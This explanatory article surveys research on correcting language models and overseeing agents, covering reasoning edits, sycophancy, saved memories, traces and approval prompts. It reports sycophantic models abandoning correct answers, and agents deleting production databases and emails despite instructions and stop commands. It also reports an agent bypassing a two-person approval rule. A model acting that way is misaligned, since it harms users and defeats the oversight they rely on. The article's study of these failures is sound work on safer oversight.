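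The table shows how often the answers of the largest model, Qwen3-235B, matched its reasoning before and after the researchers edited it.

| Task | What the researchers edited | Match before the edit | Match after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading a chemistry answer | Rubric items | 83% | 83% |
| Checking a statement against a table | The query used to check it | 66% | 77% |
| Fact-checking a claim | Answers to yes-or-no questions | 45% | 12% |
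| Predicting a program's output | Values at each step of the program | 74% | 17% |

The model followed edits to the rubric fairly well, but mostly ignored edits to the program's steps. Somov and colleagues think the difference depends on whether the model can get the answer without the intermediate reasoning. It can work out the output directly from the program, but it has a harder time guessing a grade without adding up the points. If so, better models won't necessarily follow edits more often, because they can solve more problems directly.

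Edits that corrected a mistake also changed the answer less reliably than edits that introduced one. Users need the opposite, because they normally edit the reasoning to correct a mistake. Perhaps whatever first misled the model about the question was still present when it answered again.

The researchers turned off Qwen's built-in reasoning mode and tested open models much weaker than the best now available, so the exact rates may not apply to a current chatbot. Some failures could also be mistakes in working out what the edited reasoning implied.

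The most effective remedy was to have an outside program calculate the answer from the model's reasoning, which removed most of the problem. In the grading example, the program would add up the edited rubric. Stronger instructions to follow the edited reasoning helped only a little. Training the models to follow edits helped considerably more, but end users can't do that.

*LIFT* (2025) describes another training method, which replaces a step in the reasoning with a false statement and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes:

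faithfulness of a step = log(probability of the answer with the original step) − log(probability with the changed step)

If the probability falls from 90% to 30%, the step scores about 1.1 (using natural logarithms). If it falls only to 88%, the step scores about 0.02, which means the model was hardly using it. The model is then trained to raise these scores.

A model that follows edits reliably will follow bad ones too. The office worker can safely correct the length of her clause, because she has the contract in front of her. But if she also changes a true statement about the law because it looks wrong to her, the model will base its answer on her mistake.

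## Correcting language models in plain words

Few chatbot users ever edit a model's concepts or reasoning. If the office worker thinks the answer about her clause is wrong, she types a sentence to that effect. The chatbot then runs the whole conversation, with her sentence at the end, through the same parameters (θ) as before:

new answer = f(conversation + correction, θ)

A model's context is the text it processes before answering. A user's correction becomes part of that context, but it has no more influence on the model than any other sentence in the conversation.

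### Where a correction goes

Some corrections outlast the conversation. A product may save a correction as a "memory" in its notes about the user. Users can often write standing instructions, such as "Assume English law". The developer may also collect conversations to train a later model.

| Where the correction goes | How long it lasts | Whom it affects | Whether the user can see and undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
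| The conversation | Until the conversation ends or gets too long for the model to read in full | That user, in that conversation | Yes, by editing the message or starting again |
| A saved memory or standing instruction | Until someone deletes or replaces it | That user, whenever the program adds it to the context | Only if the product shows what it has saved |
| Data for later training | Indefinitely, if the developer uses it | Potentially everyone who uses the later model | Usually not, though some products let users opt out in advance |

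In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe that most end users have little influence over how developers design language models. They describe fine-tuning, which changes a model's parameters, as a heavyweight way to gain some control, and mention personal memory stores as another option.

*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) measures how long a correction lasts if it isn't saved. The researchers criticized about 6,400 replies in which four models had answered prompts instead of refusing them. Every time, the model acknowledged the harm and accepted the criticism. The researchers then sent the original prompts in new conversations, on the same day and a week later, and the models again answered at least 99% of them.

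### Saying only that an answer is wrong

Even within one conversation, an objection may not fix the error. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked small open models short factual questions and varied the user's reply. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, repeated 81 wrong answers when asked to answer again. Further requests fixed two of these, and a new chat fixed none. When the user supplied the right answer, the model adopted it in 75% to 95% of cases, depending on the phrasing.

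Models also often adopted plausible wrong answers from the user. So if the office worker proposes an answer and the chatbot agrees, she has learned little about whether her answer is right.

Evidence also helped, but only if it contained the answer. A retrieved sentence with the answer fixed 67% to 76% of persistent errors, while one without it fixed at most 16%. In the worst case, sentences without the answer made a model abandon 70% of its correct answers.

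In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) got better results from objections alone. Small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and the user then expressed doubt about each answer and asked, "Are you sure?" Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers when its replies were limited to 96 tokens, and 43% when the limit was 1,024 tokens.

The type of question probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. A model can redo a calculation, but it can't work out a fact it never learned. Multiple choice also makes a model more likely to correct its answer by luck, because after ruling out one wrong option of four, it has a one in three chance of guessing the right one.

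With the longer replies, Qwen3-4B also gave up 13.6% of its correct answers. Lee combines the two effects in a formula:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

Here a is the share of answers that were right at first, c is the share of wrong answers the model fixes, and k is the share of right answers it gives up. Qwen3-4B was right on 66% of the questions at first, fixed 43.2% of its wrong answers, and gave up 13.6% of its right ones. It gained 0.34 × 43.2 = 14.7 points and lost 0.66 × 13.6 = 9.0, for a net gain of 5.7. Objecting to every answer helps only if a is below c/(c + k), which is 76% for this model.

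Suppose the office worker's chatbot has the same c and k but is right 90% of the time. If she objects to all of its answers to 1,000 questions, it will fix 43 of the 100 wrong ones and give up 122 of the 900 right ones. She would do better to object only to answers she has a reason to doubt, since a larger share of those will be wrong.

The rates also vary with the questions. On a set of science questions that Qwen3-4B got right 86% of the time, objections led it to change only 3.6% of its right answers and raised its accuracy by 3.9 percentage points.

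### When the user is mistaken

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to defer to users at the expense of accuracy. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), earlier studies found that challenges such as "Are you sure?" led chat models to drop a correct answer on 10% to 80% of items, depending on the model and the wording.

The best current models do much better on at least one demanding test. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 200 engineering problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars that support roofs and bridges. Each model first tried to solve the problems. It then received a correct solution with a message from a student, who insisted that the work was wrong because friends, a professor and the answer key all disagreed. The results for six of the models were as follows.

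| Model | Solved the problem itself | Confirmed the student's correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |

Some models rejected correct solutions to problems they had solved themselves. Gemini 4 Argon did this on 1.6% of such problems and GLM-5.3-Flash on 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved almost as many problems as the best models but gave in to mistaken users far more often, so skill at a task does not reliably predict how a model responds when the user is wrong.

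Apostolakis and colleagues didn't test how the models judged the same correct work after a neutral question, so some models may find fault too readily even without pressure. The student's message contained false evidence as well as pressure. Some doubt would be reasonable if a professor and an answer key really did disagree with a solution, but the models had everything they needed to check the work.

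### Apologies and repairs

Language models often apologize when users challenge their answers, and it is easy to mistake the apology for a correction. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 32,340 replies from 14 models to such challenges. About a third of the replies contained an apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim, compared with 68% of the replies without one. An apology is therefore only a weak sign that the model has changed its claim.

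The models were often right to keep their claims, since about 96% of the original answers to factual questions were correct and the researchers challenged correct and incorrect answers alike. The share of replies that abandoned the claim ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. On legal advice, 49% of replies referred the question to an outside authority, such as a lawyer, which would not help the office worker.

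A model may acknowledge a correction without acting on it, or act on it without acknowledging it. In *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), models acknowledged 93.5% of corrections to coding tasks but revised their work in only 86.4% of cases. On writing tasks, they revised their work in 94.3% of cases but acknowledged only 84.0% of corrections. The office worker should therefore compare the new answer with the old one rather than rely on the model's acknowledgment.

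Assistants often fail to fix a problem that a user complains about, even when the problem is easy to see. *UXBench Pro* (2026) tested whether assistants could repair real failures and used an automated judge to rate the new replies. The assistants repaired 55% of factual errors, but only 33% of replies that were too long and 32% of those with bad formatting.

### Corrections with clinical content

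In most of these tests, the user said that something was wrong without explaining what. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, compared objections of this kind with detailed corrections. They replayed 300 medical cases to AI systems in stages, and at each stage the system recommended tests and treatment using only the evidence available by then. After a system's first significant error, they continued the case from the same point in four ways:

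- The system got no feedback.
- It got a bare rejection, which told it to reconsider its decision but gave no reason.
- It got a structured correction that named the problem, the right action and the clinical reason.
- It got the same correction written as ordinary prose.

Annotators with clinical backgrounds rated 150 of these errors and what followed, without knowing which feedback the system had received. Senior physicians settled the larger disagreements. In this table, a new problem is one that appeared within the next two stages, was unrelated to the original error, and could cause moderate or severe harm.

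| Source of the cases | Fixed after bare rejection | Fixed after structured correction | New problem after bare rejection | New problem after structured correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital in China | 26% | 74% | 19% | 28% |
| MIMIC-IV, US hospital records | 16% | 79% | 16% | 33% |
| ASCENT, teaching cases | 32% | 67% | 25% | 31% |
| All | 24.8% | 73.6% | 19.7% | 30.2% |

The systems fixed 24.0% of the errors with no feedback, and a bare rejection barely improved on that. The format of a detailed correction also made little difference, with the prose version fixing 72.6% of the errors.

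Structured corrections fixed far more errors, but only 39.6% of them fixed the error, led to a defensible decision and created no new potentially harmful problem. Chen and colleagues suggest that some corrections went out of date. For example, a correction might rightly tell the system to withhold a drug until a test result arrives, but the system might keep withholding it after the result shows that the drug is safe. Claims unsupported by the latest evidence made up 21% of the new problems after structured corrections and 13% after bare rejections, so outdated corrections can explain only part of the increase.

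The size of the increase is uncertain because the 10.5-point difference has a 95% interval from about 2 to 19, and annotators often disagreed about what counted as harmful. They confirmed that the original decision was an error in only 84 of the 150 cases. In those 84, structured corrections had a slightly larger advantage in fixing errors, 54 points instead of 49.

A model, not a user, drafted these corrections from the evidence available at the time, the faulty decision, and a description of the error from the model that had judged the decision. The judging model had the patient's final diagnosis and physicians' criteria for the disease. Annotators still considered only 72% of the corrections clinically valid, and thought that 9% introduced a new risk.

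The 73.6% therefore measures how systems respond when the source of the correction has been told what went wrong. A patient who can only say "that is wrong" is closer to the bare rejection, which in these figures worked about as well as saying nothing.

The office worker can point out that the court decision concerned an employee's contract while hers is between two companies, but she doesn't know the right answer. Chen and colleagues didn't test corrections that identify an error without giving the right answer. Tran's results suggest that such corrections might not help much if the model hasn't already learned a better answer. The office worker may still be able to get the chatbot to stop relying on the court decision and see whether it has any other support for its conclusion.

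### Saved corrections

If a chatbot saves a user's correction, the user may not have to repeat it. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that turns users' corrections into rules with a stated scope. The researchers let agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) learn from corrections, then tested them on new tasks without further corrections. The agents repeated far fewer violations of the users' preferences and did the tasks about as well as before. However, the users were simulated and presumably gave clearer corrections than a busy person would.

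A saved rule can also spread to cases where it doesn't belong. *The Memory Trap* (2026) gives examples in which agents saved notes after harmless requests and later applied them too widely:

- A user asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for blunt criticism of his arguments. The resulting note led it to mark down a mathematical proof to which human graders had given full marks.
- Claude Opus 4.7 saved a note after deleting a scratch file. In all ten runs with that note, it did something unsafe on a later task, such as deleting a step that limited who could open confidential case files.

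These examples show how badly a note can go wrong, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes milder cases. An agent may apply a user's preference for quick decisions to a decision she shares with other people, or let an old interest shape its answer even though it has recognized a newer one.

A correct rule can cause an error if it depends on information the model doesn't have. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), an agent had learned to load a list page by page until a page contained fewer items than the page limit. It applied the rule with an assumed limit of 20, but the service sent five items at a time. The agent received five items, treated that page as the last, and missed the rest. It had completed this task before it had the rule.

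The developers fixed the rule by hand, telling the agent to set the limit itself and continue until a page came back empty. The agent could then complete the task again, and success on the hardest group of tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%. Many earlier episodes had supported the original wording, which shows that a rule can be unsafe even when it has often worked. A user's correction can also be unsafe, even if it has worked on the last ten questions.

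### Edits the user can accept or reject

A user who asks a chatbot to correct one sentence in a document may get back a whole new document, and then has to find out what else changed. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 64 workers, 17% of whom said they copied the chatbot's whole new version into their work.

Their tool, InkSync, shows the model's suggestions as insertions and deletions in the user's own draft. She can accept or dismiss each one, so a request to fix the second paragraph can't quietly alter the fifth. The tool also helps her check any facts the model adds, in three stages:

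1. It warns her if an edit contains new, unverified information.
2. If she clicks "Verify", it suggests web searches that could confirm or refute the information.
3. After editing, it highlights all the remaining text that came from the model, so that she or someone else can audit it.

To give the warning, the model only has to check whether the draft already contained a fact, not whether the fact is true. Laban and colleagues checked 200 edits by hand and agreed with 97.5% of the model's labels. But an edit that only removes something, such as a condition in a contract, might not trigger a warning because it adds no new information.

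In a test of the checks, 35 people customized emails for a fictional travel agency. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to put errors in some of its suggestions, and about half the suggested edits were wrong. People kept 23.4% of the wrong edits out of their emails without the warnings and searches, and 43.5% with them. When participants also audited the finished email, they caught 73% across the two stages.

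The tool made checking fairly quick, at 44 seconds per check on average. People still started only about two checks per email, although the chatbot suggested about six edits. They apparently did the task first without warnings, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The main results also cover only the wrong edits, so they don't show whether people became better at telling good edits from bad or just dismissed more of both.

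*Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "co-audit" for tools that help people double-check content from a generative model. These tools complement prompt engineering, which helps the user write a better request. The paper's main example is spreadsheets, where errors are common and can have serious consequences. If a chatbot writes a formula for the total price of an order, for instance, a co-audit tool could show the subtotal, discount and tax in separate columns. A user who couldn't have written the formula might still see that it applies the discount twice and could then tell the chatbot what to fix.

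### Lists of memories and rules

Saved corrections need a similar display, because a user can't fix a rule she doesn't know about. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested ways to undo a user's claim after an agent had saved it. Editing the saved notes reduced later failures more than taking the claim back in conversation. A strong instruction during saving worked as well as two rounds of editing afterwards. This suggests that a chatbot should show the user a proposed memory before saving it.

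The wording of a saved correction also affects when it is applied. A chatbot might save the office worker's complaint as "Don't cite employment cases", which would do harm the next time she asks about an employee's contract. "For contracts between companies, don't rely on employment cases" limits the rule to the contracts it was meant for. *Decision Context* (2026) lists limiting a rule's scope among the problems that a memory for corrections has to solve, along with handling corrections that replace or contradict earlier ones. It also recommends that the system do nothing by default when no change is needed, since a misapplied rule can make an agent perform worse than it would with no memory.

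Some systems resolve contradictions automatically. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* mentions one from Anthropic that keeps the most recent value and removes outdated entries. This works well if the user has moved house, but not if the newer entry is her own mistake. A list that kept the earlier version and the date of each change would let her restore the correct one.

She would still have to work out which entry caused a bad answer, which could be difficult with fifty entries. The chatbot could help by listing the entries it added to the context for each answer. It could also rerun a few of her earlier questions whenever she changes a rule and show her which answers changed.

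## Checking and correcting agents that work in many steps

Suppose the office worker wants to know which of her firm's 40 supplier contracts contain a clause that restricts hiring, and to ask those suppliers to drop it. She gives the job to an agent that can use her firm's software. The agent opens the contracts, looks for the clause, fills in a spreadsheet and emails the suppliers. Half an hour later, it reports that 11 contracts contain the clause and that it has emailed all 11 suppliers.

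The spreadsheet can look perfect even if a step went wrong. Perhaps three contracts were scanned images that the agent couldn't search, and it recorded them as having no such clause. She could discover this by reading all 40 contracts, but at 10 minutes each that would take almost seven hours, which is the work she wanted to avoid. If the agent emailed the wrong supplier, she can't take the email back.

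Long tasks also leave more room for error. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never fixes a mistake will complete 50 steps without an error only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

Agents can now attempt very long tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures this with a "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model is expected to complete in half of its attempts. The agent usually works several times faster than the expert. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours for public models on METR's newer, harder tasks, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

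If reviewing a task takes a tenth as long as doing it, an office worker needs six minutes to review a one-hour task and almost three hours to review a 27-hour one. She can't safely skip the review, because a model fails about half the tasks that are as long as its time horizon. METR can count these failures because its tasks, mostly in software, have clear success criteria that a program can check. The office worker has no such program, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

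### Controls and what they ask of the user

A user can check an agent's work by reading its trace, the record of its plan, actions and reasons shown in the interface. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people use traces in Magentic-UI. This interface gives users several ways to stay in control of an agent that browses the web, runs code and works with files.

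| Control | What the user can do | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the plan | Change the agent's proposed steps before it starts | To foresee what could go wrong |
| Taking over | Operate the browser herself, then hand it back | To notice trouble as it happens and know what to do instead |
| Approving actions | Allow or refuse an action that can't be reversed | To remember what she asked for and spot a mismatch |
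| Reviewing the trace | Read the actions, reasons and summaries, and look at screenshots | Time, and some idea of which steps matter |

All four controls depend on the user recognizing a problem. Someone who wants museum tickets can edit the plan so that the agent uses the museum's own website, but she won't think to change the date unless she knows the museum is closed that day. Helping to write the plan may not make users better judges of the agent, either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a finding by He and others that involving users in planning did not support appropriate trust.

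### Small errors in a long trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI. All were familiar with agents but new to this one. The participants ran three tasks at the same time, since people often want to do something else while an agent works. The results below exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

| Task | Attempts with a wrong result |
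|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the cart | 1 of 9 |
| Save all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site to a file | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

These results are for the person and the agent together, so each error is one that the person missed, accepted or failed to fix. The one pizza error involved side dishes. The participant believed the trace, which showed three items in the cart, but the browser showed only two. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it instead. Three people noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer.

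Some people noticed signs of a problem but carried on. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official site but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another got five of the six tuna recipes and considered that "probably good enough", which is reasonable for a list of recipes but would not be for a list of contracts.

Twelve people are enough to show that this problem exists, but too few to measure its rate precisely. With 10 wrong results out of 12, the true rate on the aquarium task could be from about 52% to 98%. With one out of nine, the rate on the pizza task could be up to about 48%. The researchers also chose tasks on which the agent sometimes made errors, so the figures don't show how often people miss errors in ordinary use.

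### Why a sensible process persuades people

Participants found the trace long and repetitive. In a second study, again with 12 people, the researchers tried three shorter displays, which they made by hand:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A short text justified the answer, with links from its key phrases to screenshots.
- A specification listed what a correct answer required, with a check mark beside each requirement the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions.

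With each display, participants judged two wrong answers and one right one. They could still open the full trace.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification looks best, but on wrong answers it led the flowchart by only six correct judgements, with 15 out of 23 compared with nine. People also took longer with it. Each display had its own set of tasks, so the errors shown with the specification may have been easier to find.

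People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical, so I would believe it".

A sensible plan is some evidence that an agent's answer is right, but the agent can still carry out a step badly. "Find the ticket prices, multiply by four visits, and compare with the annual pass" is the right plan for the aquarium task, but the agent can follow it using a price it guessed. Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and the plan looks sensible for 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. Seeing a sensible plan then raises the chance that the answer is right from 50% to only about 51%. The user would learn much more by asking where the youth price came from.

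Designers can't simply hide the process, though. One participant used it to notice that the agent had skipped a required check on whether a review's author had a child. Others felt lost when they saw requirements without the steps behind them, and participants went back to the full trace more often with the specification than with the other displays. They particularly valued the list of assumptions because it showed them choices the agent could have made differently.

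### A faster display that missed as many errors

For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the trace. Users could click on a requirement or assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot. A green check mark meant that the agent had met a requirement, a red cross that something contradicted it, and a yellow question mark that the answer was unknown. The researchers based these marks on the agent's reasoning, so a false claim in the trace also got a green check mark.

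Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the new display for four and the ordinary trace for the other four. The table gives each difference as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
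|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The small gain in accuracy came from the right answers, because people rejected two of them with the ordinary trace and none with the new display. The published averages imply that people caught the same number of wrong answers, 13 of 24, with each.

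The other two results are uncertain as well. The interval for time includes zero, so the new display may not have saved time. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, and it is based on 11 missed errors with each display. A study of this kind would need roughly 240 people to detect an accuracy effect of 0.18 reliably.

Higher confidence when users miss an error would still be a serious drawback if a larger study confirmed it, because confident users have less reason to look again. The researchers suspect that the green check marks caused it. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. The study may overstate how well both displays would work in daily use, because participants could browse the web freely and many did the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't normally put in that much effort.

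### When checking comes too late

A user can reject a wrong answer after reading it, but an agent may have acted before the user can check its work. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, 2026) analyzed 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures and sorted them into 12 overlapping types. They also recorded whether a person was involved in each action, as in a chat, or the agent worked alone between check-ins. Four of the types concern what happens after an error.

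| What went wrong | Incidents | Person involved throughout | Agent working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it had effects | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| People saw the failure but had no time to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the system or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody could undo or properly correct the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |

Unnoticed errors usually looked like correct output. For example, Lovable's app-building agent wrote an access check with its logic reversed, so it let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 apps went live with this flaw.

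In other cases, people could see the failure but couldn't stop it in time. A coding agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. When another agent began deleting the emails of a director at Meta who works on AI alignment, she sent stop commands from her phone, but it kept going. By the time she reached her computer and shut the agent down, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

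The counts don't show how common each type is, because the databases contain only failures that became public and probably leave out most errors that nobody noticed. But it makes sense that people ran out of time mainly when the agent was working alone, because in a chat the user normally reads the output before anything happens.

Telling an agent not to do something doesn't reliably prevent it. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent weighs a written prohibition against its other instructions rather than treating it as a hard limit. Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database after the founder had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Approval steps can also fail. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access rights, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes to a live system.

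The office worker would therefore be safer giving her agent an email account that can save drafts but can't send them than telling it not to send anything. If the agent then picks the wrong supplier, she can delete the draft.

### When to step in

People can also stop an agent partway through a task. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded when people did this. Twenty people each completed 20 web tasks with an agent and chose 10 of the tasks themselves. On the other 10, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person took 1.6.

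Participants stepped in when the agent made a mistake, got stuck, or reached a web page that was too complicated for it. They also stepped in over preferences, some of which they hadn't mentioned. For example, someone might ask for toothpaste and think of the brand only when the agent is about to buy the wrong one. Some participants hardly ever intervened, some stepped in briefly and handed control back, and others took over late in the task and finished it themselves.

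Huq and colleagues trained models to predict when a user would intervene, so that the agent could ask the user at that point. Users rated agents with this feature 36.8% more useful. But the models learn to predict when people do intervene, which isn't always when they should. If users overlook a ticket price that the agent guessed, a model trained on their behavior will learn not to predict an intervention there, and the agent won't ask about the price.

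Agents fix many of their own errors, so interrupting them at every error would often be unnecessary. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found 1,403 errors in 1,259 traces, and the agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) without help. In one trace, the agent typed a departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake at the next step, and soon reopened the airline's site.

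The agents recovered from 54.8% of errors on a set of desktop and browser tasks and from 32.8% on a separate set of web tasks. The agents and models differed between the two sets, so the tasks may not explain the gap. Recovery typically took two steps on the first set and three on the second, though the slowest recovery took 78.

These figures support waiting briefly before stepping in. On the first set, at least half of the recoveries happened within two steps. An error that remains after two steps therefore has at most about a 38% chance of later recovery, compared with 55% at the start. Duan and colleagues didn't test what happens when someone steps in, and their agents used models that are now old, so the best wait for a current agent could differ.

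Waiting is safe only if the user can undo the agent's next few steps. The office worker can let her agent continue for a moment if she sees it open the wrong folder, but she should stop it immediately if she sees that it is about to email the wrong person.

She can do neither if she doesn't see the error. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 people with at least basic Python skills. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. On two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent" defect that passed the automatic checks, and on another two the checks failed visibly. The instructions explained that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

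Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although the repair itself presumably took some of the extra time.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

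### Approving more and interrupting more

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

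Experienced users approve even more freely. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study from early 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 or more did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. These figures come from jc-aiwiki, a website that summarizes the study.

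People may become complacent, or they may sensibly stop approving every step and watch for trouble instead, which is roughly how Anthropic describes it.

Careful and careless users can both have high approval rates. Suppose five of every 1,000 commands are dangerous. A user who reads every request and refuses only those five will approve 99.5%, while one who refuses 30 requests at random will approve 97% and probably stop none of the dangerous ones. Telling these users apart requires knowing which commands were dangerous.

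Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a dangerous command when an agent asked for approval. Partway through each session, it replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop looks like fatigue, though testers who got through 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

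An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only six that the check missed, so adding their review to the check would have raised the total to 943.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little at stake, so people may do better at work. Anthropic was also defending a decision to replace most approval requests with this check. The 89% doesn't measure how often the check blocks harmless commands. Still, human approval would have to be several times more effective in real use than in the test to come close to 89%.

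Some of the usage data support the more favorable reading. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan is short, comes before the work starts, and depends on what the user wants, which she knows better than the agent does. People seem to put their effort where it is most useful, as the cost-benefit account would predict. However, a user may reject a plan because she has changed her mind rather than because she has found an error.

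The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence because some interruptions by experienced users may replace refusals. When users let the agent run, they have to interrupt it to stop an action that they could have refused if they were approving each one. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote in a heading about the same data that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

The rise in automatic approval may have causes other than growing trust. Anthropic points out, in a passage reposted by The Greek Courier, that manual approval was the default, so some users may have changed the setting to match their preferences as they learned the product. People who still use an agent after 750 sessions may also have trusted it more from the start.

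Watching an agent for trouble helps users only when the trouble is visible. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who knew more Python were better at fixing silent defects, but people with more experience of agents were not. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of them and beginners 17%. Experience with an agent may teach users when it tends to get stuck, but it apparently doesn't teach them to recognize bad code that passes its tests.

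It therefore seems sensible for users to stop approving every step, mainly because those approvals catch so little. The data don't show that experienced users catch more by watching. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The office worker could divide her attention in a similar way. Her agent can open contracts and write drafts without asking. Before it sends anything, it should stop once and show her the 11 suppliers, the clause it found in each contract, and a list of any contracts it couldn't read. She can check 11 clauses in a few minutes. The list would include the three scanned contracts, provided the agent recorded that it couldn't read them.
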